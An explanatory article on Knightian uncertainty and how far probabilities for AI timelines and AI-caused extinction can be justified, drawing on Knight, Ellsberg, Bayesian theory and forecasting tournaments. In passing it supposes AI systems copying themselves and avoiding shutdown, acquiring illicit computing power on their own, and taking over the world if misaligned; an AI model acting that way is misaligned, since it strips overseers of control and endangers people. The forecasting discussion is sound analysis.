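# Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns in forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

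## What is Knightian uncertainty, and do AI forecasts involve it?

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome for which no well-founded probability is available. The term comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 contrasted it with risk, where such a probability exists. A casino faces risk at the roulette table because it can calculate the odds, while an inventor has no comparable basis for estimating whether anyone will buy a new kind of machine. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because researchers, executives and forecasters keep publishing numbers about its future. Some give an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Others give a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics argue that nobody knows enough for these numbers to be taken at face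 value.

That complaint reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quoted Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The worry was superintelligence reached through repeated self-improvement, according to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Hubinger called the risk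 from present models low, and his figure did not concern them.

Commentators asked where the 10% had come from. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026) called the number "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and quoted the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made a similar argument.

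Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, agreed with both camps. In a BBC interview that month, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes both remarks. Hinton also said that an answer of only 1% would be silly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Six weeks later, the headline of an El País article by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". If he was answering the same question, his estimate fell tenfold in six weeks, but the headline includes no deadline, so the question may have been different.

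Between those two interviews, Hinton also responded to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had dismissed Hinton's earlier range of 10% to 20% as "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton described the range as a pointer to a serious risk, not a specific prediction, and said that you would not board a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Few people would board at 1% either, so his argument hardly depends on the figure. But for more finely balanced choices, such as how much benefit to give up for how much delay, 1% and 20% can lead to different decisions, so the grounds for the number matter.

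### Knight's distinction and the Bayesian reply

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight sorted probabilities by their source. Some come from symmetry, as with a fair die, where each of the six equal faces has a one in six chance. Others come from counting. A champagne maker cannot say which bottle will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can enter the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight thought neither method works for most business decisions. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no set of similar cases to count, because the situation is nearly unique. Knight used this to explain profit as the reward for bearing hazards that no insurer can price.

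Knight's manufacturer forms an estimate, and even has some sense of how far to trust it, but the estimate has no basis that would oblige anyone else to share it. Hubinger's 10% fits this description well. There are no past cases of companies building superintelligence from which to calculate how often each outcome follows, and no symmetry makes the possible outcomes equally likely.

Bayesians deny that the missing basis changes anything in principle. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated probability as credence, a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, which they measured by bets. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain regards ten cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Credences also have to be consistent with each other. A person who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and another 60 cents for a ticket on no rain would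 spend $1.20 to get back one dollar whatever the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as though they assigned exactly one probability to every event, including wars as well as dice rolls. On the Bayesian view, Hubinger's figure is meaningful without a record of past extinctions because it is a degree of belief, and Knight's uncertainty is belief based on thin evidence.

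The Bayesian reply establishes less than it may appear to, because coherence only constrains how one person's credences relate to each other. A person can coherently hold a p(doom) of 0.01% or of 90%. A coherent p(doom) therefore describes what its holder believes, and other people need a further reason to adopt it.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described a case in which sensible people seem to have no single credence. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and choose beforehand between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. People commonly choose red. Next you choose between winning $100 if it is black or yellow and winning $100 if it is red or yellow. People commonly choose black or yellow.

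Each choice looks natural because it is the bet with known odds (one third for red, two thirds for black or yellow). To recover the credence behind these choices, we can call P(black) *b*. Since P(red) is 1/3, P(yellow) is 2/3 − *b*.

- Preferring red to black requires 1/3 > *b*.
- Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), which simplifies to *b* > 1/3.

No number is both below and above one third. Odd attitudes to money don't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same prize.

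A strict Bayesian calls this pattern a mistake, because the second pair of bets is just the first pair with a win on yellow added to both sides, and adding the same thing to both should not reverse a preference. Ellsberg replied that many careful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after reflection. That doesn't prove the choices are rational, but it does draw attention to how much a person knows, which a single probability leaves out. Someone who assumes the 60 black and yellow balls are evenly split gives black a credence of 1/3, the same as red, though they know a good deal about red and almost nothing about black. Some theorists would instead represent the belief about black with an imprecise credence, the whole range from 0 to 2/3.

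AI forecasting is harder than the urn problem in at least one respect. At most 60 of the urn's 90 balls can be black, which puts a firm limit on the probability of drawing one, but nobody has supplied a similar limit for the probability of extinction.

### Three layers of uncertainty

The debate over AI forecasts tends to conflate three conditions that cause different problems. The urn example illustrates only one of them, in which we know all the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The question "Will AI have killed all humans by September 2036?" is of this kind, because the answer is yes or no and only the probability is in dispute.

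Model uncertainty is a deeper kind of uncertainty, about whether the model behind a forecast is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will take over software engineering. Its milestone, the "Automated Coder", is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The original model drew on measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Only three months after the model was published, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date for this milestone given by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, from late 2029 to mid 2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, citing improvements in both the modelling and the evidence.

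These are real measurements, and they give timelines a firmer basis than p(doom) has. But going from a trend in coding tasks to the replacement of a profession requires judgement, and doubt about that step can outweigh the model's output. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030, and the forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The other case contributes between 0 and 30 percentage points, depending on how likely the milestone is if the model is wrong. The total is therefore between 35% and 65%, and the forecaster has to narrow that range by judgement because the model can't.

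Unknown unknowns are possibilities that nobody has thought of, so they appear in no model or list. They are central to *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King (a former governor of the Bank of England). Kay and King use the term "radical uncertainty" for uncertainty that people can neither remove by looking something up nor represent with a known probability distribution, often because they cannot describe the possible outcomes. They conclude that attaching probabilities in such cases is a pretence and that it is better to ask what is going on. Harford retells a business example from the planner Kees van der Heijden. A leading maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not think seriously about what form that power would take. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the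 company could have failed to foresee laptops and game consoles.

Unknown unknowns cause more trouble for some forecasts than for others. The question of whether AI will kill all humans is still well defined, because it covers every route to that outcome, including routes nobody has imagined. But unknown unknowns do undermine any estimate made by listing routes and adding up their chances, because the sum omits unlisted routes. It also omits defences that nobody has thought of, so it is not obvious whether the total is too high or too low.

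### AI timelines stated in full

Most forecasters give AI timelines that span many years, though newspapers usually report a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord describes this in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The table gives Ord's forecast and three others as they stood in the essay. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of long timelines. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster who interviews AI researchers.

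| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Spread or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mode 2028, median 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 |
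| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | No interval given |
| Patel | AI that learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 | No interval given |

Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. The distribution peaks in 2028, the year a headline would probably use, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The distribution puts 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. In Forethought's essay, a hypothetical policymaker hears all this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, though it slightly understates the information in the curve, and far better than "four years".

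Ord thinks everyone should hold a distribution of roughly this shape, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast amounts to near-certainty that most of them are wrong. Second, the experts' own distributions are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions had moved towards each other, Kokotajlo's later and Erdil's earlier.

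Ord writes that there "just isn't enough evidence to pin it down", which sounds like Knightian uncertainty, but he responds as a Bayesian would, with one very wide probability distribution. That distribution still gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, and Ord uses this figure to work out that a book needing five years to take effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. A follower of Knight would agree that the range of possible dates is wide but question whether the 1 in 5 figure is justified. Averaging the experts' distributions is a sensible response to model uncertainty because it spreads belief over several models, but it doesn't account for possibilities missing from all of them. The essay notes that large language models did not exist nine years earlier.

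### How wording moves the answer

Part of the spread in these forecasts reflects how the question is worded rather than uncertainty about the future. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers in two different ways when machines would overtake human workers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

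An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The survey is old, and its dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. It is still useful evidence about forecasting, because one group of experts gave inconsistent answers to logically connected questions, which suggests that they did not have a settled probability distribution in mind.

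Estimates of p(doom) are defined even more loosely. Shendruk lists figures from above 0% for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to above 95% for the author Eliezer Yudkowsky, without a deadline for any of them. The same article restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half and makes the claim far more alarming.

Even careful wording leaves some vagueness in a forecast. Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley, but as they climb into it they cannot say at which step they entered. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify as AGI. Ord uses a stricter standard but grants that this is debatable. Two people could therefore agree on everything AI can do today and still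 disagree about whether a forecast of AGI's arrival has come true.

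## Can anyone justify a probability for an event without precedent?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the academics Shendruk quoted, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has good enough grounds for these estimates for governments to act on them. They reasoned that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast has to justify it to those who lose out, such as companies that would gain from openly released AI models, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes no explanation because readers can ignore them. They therefore asked how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and found only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and personal judgement.

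### Past cases, theory and judgement

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for the new one. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and the insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. For extinction from AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these provides much evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

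To deduce a probability, forecasters need a theory they can trust, as they have for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts should occur from records of thousands of small ones. Physics and some nuclear test data then give a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The resulting estimate is respectable because the mechanism is known, even though no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. This contradicts a claim included in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of opinions about AI risk, that a valid probability requires both prior occurrences and known mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no equivalent theory for AI.

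A large dataset cannot make up for a missing theory. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, takes a trend that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to an attack that kills everyone. The result is a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more, so a slight downward bend in the trend line would reduce the estimate a thousandfold or more.

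That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Such numbers can depend largely on how the question is asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, respondents asked for a percentage gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. Most of these people had probably never considered the question before, so the result may not carry over to specialists.

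Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction. They also welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn about how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy.

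Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is more confident than their argument allows. They urge governments not to restrict AI development because restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh L. Englander, commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions would raise it. In a footnote to the essay, they partly anticipate this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. But that is a principle about government, and people who think unrestricted development also imposes on the public will not accept it.

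*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned NASA not to launch it had no large statistical trials to cite, but officials still had to decide. When doing nothing is itself an option, officials have to work with whatever rough expert probabilities they can get. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI forecasters, since the engineers could point to a particular seal and to damage on earlier flights. But it does show that a government still has to decide even if it refuses to use a weak estimate.

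### What a percentage reports

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. He argues first that percentages are more precise than words. Suppose engineers conclude that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might act differently on each. Adding "very unlikely" and "extraordinarily unlikely" helps a little, but a percentage scale gives a hundred grades that everyone can put in order.

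The second part answers the complaint that a number pretends to knowledge. Alexander asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

- a fair coin
- a coin that you suspect is biased, without knowing which way
- an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how

The answer is 50% each time, though you know a great deal about the first case and almost nothing about the last. A probability measures how likely one outcome is compared with the others, and how much evidence lies behind it is a separate question. Ellsberg thought that how much a person knows could reasonably affect which bet they take, whereas Alexander thinks it need not affect the probability they assign.

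Alexander applies this to AI by saying that someone with no knowledge should give 50% to AI destroying the world. That depends on counting two outcomes. If we count three (extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither), the same reasoning gives one third, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a number. The post's better argument is that nobody is that ignorant. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which suggests starting with a low probability, and AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention, which suggests raising it. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify how far to raise it. Alexander shows that a percentage is a legitimate way to state an opinion, and they don't dispute that, but they ask why a government should adopt the opinion.

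Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about forecasting, suggests reporting a probability together with its resilience, meaning how little it would be expected to move after more evidence or thought. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, he imagines guessing a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Rounding to 10% would sound more modest, but it would put an error of one sixth into every later calculation. Lewis would rather keep the 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move it by 6 percentage points. The forecaster can't know which way it will move. If the extra work is equally likely to lead to 18% or 6%, the average is the 12% already stated, and a forecaster who expected a rise on balance should have given a higher number from the start.

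This measure can mislead for p(doom). Five more hours of thinking might barely move an estimate because it already reflects the evidence, or because no available evidence bears on the question. Lewis's other version handles this better because it compares the guess with a better forecaster's. Someone might say "12%, but I'm 95% sure that the median superforecaster would say something between 0% and 45%". Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. That range can stay wide however long the speaker thinks.

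In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman points out that they themselves call the risk possibly "negligible", which is a forecast in words that different readers will interpret differently. They also recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and Hickman asks what range. The question is fair because a costly precaution that makes sense if the risk is 10% may not if it is one in a million.

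Hickman also argues that stating probabilities shows how people would respond to evidence. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. They also estimate the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic puts at 1% and the worried person at 80%. If the attack happened, Hickman has the sceptic raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand and the worried person raise theirs to 10.2%.

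The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk afterwards, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's supposed total. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance can raise their estimate of the risk at most a hundredfold after seeing it, in this case to one in 10,000. The error somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if both people had spoken only of "small" and "serious" risks. Even with the error corrected, a government still wouldn't know which of the two to believe.

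### When the model itself may be wrong

Suppose a forecaster does have a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that its output is only the probability of the event if the model is sound. With X for the catastrophe and M for the model being sound (they write A, for the argument), the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|M)P(M) + P(X|not M)P(not M)

The second term covers the case where the model is wrong. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

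Such flaws do occur. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator in New York put the yearly risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did notice a flaw in the argument, after the machine had been running for five years.

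For AI, take an invented model that gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, and a forecaster who trusts it at 90%. If the risk is also 0.1% when the model is wrong, doubt about the model changes nothing. If it is 20%, the total is about twenty times higher:

- 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.1%
- 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

In the second case, 2 of the 2.09 percentage points come from the possibility that the model is wrong, and no model supplies that figure. If one did, we would have to account for the chance that it is wrong too.

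Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, concludes that forecasters must estimate the second term and include it, since it often dominates for improbable disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who does this will always end up with a guess. Both are right about the arithmetic, but leaving the second term out amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one.

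Modesty is not a reliable guide to estimating the second term. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A forecaster who sets the second term at 20% because "we just don't know" may be making the same mistake.

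Ord and colleagues used the formula without estimating every term. They considered the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, and asked what someone would have to believe to find it acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. In the AI example, someone who would accept a total risk of 1% has to believe that the risk is below 9.1% if the model is wrong. It is easier to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold than to estimate it exactly, though people can still disagree about that judgment.

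Dividing the event into steps helps less than it seems to. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) into four probabilities, but nobody had yet asked experts for them, so the inputs are "rough numerical guesses". Multiplying guesses can also hide how the steps depend on each other. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. According to titotal, the most likely error was ignoring the correlation between stages, because a candidate who gets through the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones.

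### Whether evidence can bring estimates together

Bayesians usually answer the worry that such probabilities are guesswork by saying that people who start with different credences should converge as evidence accumulates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they won't converge for AI. It defines a canonical probability as one that, given the evidence, is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits move every serious model towards the same answer.

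The argument uses Bayes' rule in its odds form, which multiplies the odds before seeing evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how much likelier the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose one person gives 1% to a theory on which AI ends in extinction and another gives it 50%. If each year's events are only 1.01 times likelier on that theory than on its rival, ten years of evidence will move the first person to 1.1% and the second to 52.5%. The post contends that rival theories of AI predict the same history up to the present, so the ratio stays near 1 and the starting credences largely determine where people end up. Even striking news may not bring people closer to agreement. If an AI system finds a large number of unknown software flaws, one person sees capabilities outrunning control and raises their estimate of the risk, while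 another sees a warning that will prompt regulation and lowers theirs.

A commenter replied that strong evidence is common, because arguments about AI catastrophe rely on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and the world contains a great deal of information about all three. The post's writer answered that a large amount of evidence doesn't help unless it favors one theory over another. If two theories predict exactly the same events, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

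That follows if the theories predict the same events, as the mathematics assumes, but whether they do is an empirical question. The software example suggests they don't, because the two people disagree about whether alarming discoveries lead to effective regulation, and evidence from other dangerous technologies bears on that. The post also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting credences in place, which cannot be true of forecasts with dates. If one theory gives a 90% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%, finding everyone alive in 2037 would favour the second by about ten to one. The post is closer to the truth for Hubinger's figure, because survival is only 1.1 times as likely on a 1% forecast as on a 10% one, so surviving the decade would barely distinguish them.

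*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* is more persuasive in its remedy than in its claim that no one can justify a probability for such an event. It proposes that people who disagree about the risk agree in advance on events that would precede a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and on whether each event should raise or lower their estimates. Without the second agreement, the same event could push their estimates further apart.

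### What listeners hear

Most people who see a p(doom) in the news take no part in these arguments. Dean Valentine, in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026), accepts that a researcher who says "20%" may mean only that extinction seems unlikely but far from impossible. But he argues that listeners assume the number has a firmer basis, because the percentages they usually get from experts, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. He compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

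Officials can misread figures too. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report this, would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times smaller.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions about how people deploy AI, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear. Few of the quoted figures come with all four. Assumptions about deployment matter especially because AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, arises only from human actions. A 10% estimate that assumes governments will intervene means something very different from one that assumes they won't.

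Valentine considers several ways to speak more carefully and finds a drawback in each. "A small but serious chance" omits the numerical estimate. Quoting the median from a survey of researchers is accurate but leaves out the speaker's own view. Declining to give a number because of Knightian uncertainty tells the listener almost nothing. The fullest option is to say that no good models exist, that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced.

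A speaker can also begin with the reasons. If someone says they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive and describes them, listeners can examine that reasoning, even if some would put the probability at 10% and others at 90%. But reasons take longer to state than a number, and Valentine notes that people rarely include careful caveats when they quote a forecast. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before the 10%, but Gold still took the figure as a claim to expertise.

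## Can track records show whose numbers to trust?

People often rely on forecasters who have been right before, even if they can't follow their reasoning. One test of a track record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Tournament organisers also use scoring rules, formulas that grade each forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Neither rule applies directly to p(doom), because nobody can score a forecast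 of extinction by 2100 before then, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, the participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, it tried to reward accuracy on questions that would take decades to settle by using what it calls reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters, and those who came closest scored best. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

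The 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question gave a median 3% chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the experts put extinction at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

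Months of argument barely narrowed these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although there was money on offer for persuading others. The format may be partly responsible. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and participants complained of slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username.

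Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the lower numbers. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. But the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar observes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method only works if harder work brings people closer to the truth, which it won't if there is no good evidence to find. Future participants also have an obvious number to copy, because the medians have been published.

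### Why the disagreement persisted

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's account of the project, found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

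The participants also looked for cruxes, questions to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would respond to a real demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair.

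Nor did the two sides disagree much about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed on what would follow:

- how long AI would then take to become far more capable than humans at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
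- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. This suggests that part of the gap for 2100 is about timing. It doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction, because the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being.

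The two groups reached these answers from different starting points, each in effect choosing its own reference class. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinctions that often followed when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the results replied that people who predict a break with the past have to argue from theory because precedent is against them. Another answered that long arguments about the future still usually turn out wrong, whoever makes them.

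The institute chose people because they disagreed, so neither 20% nor 0.12% is an estimate of what experts in general believe. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In Wave 9, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that, within five years, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting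 Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for each scenario, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures.

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The conditional figures are more useful than the total because the total mixes a view about the speed of AI with a view about its danger. Suppose one person expects a 2% risk of catastrophe if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and gives rapid progress a 37.5% chance. Another expects 5% either way. Both report 5% overall, but if progress proves rapid, the first should move to 10% and the second should stay at 5%.

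A follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament separated the same two views. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the AGI assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists.

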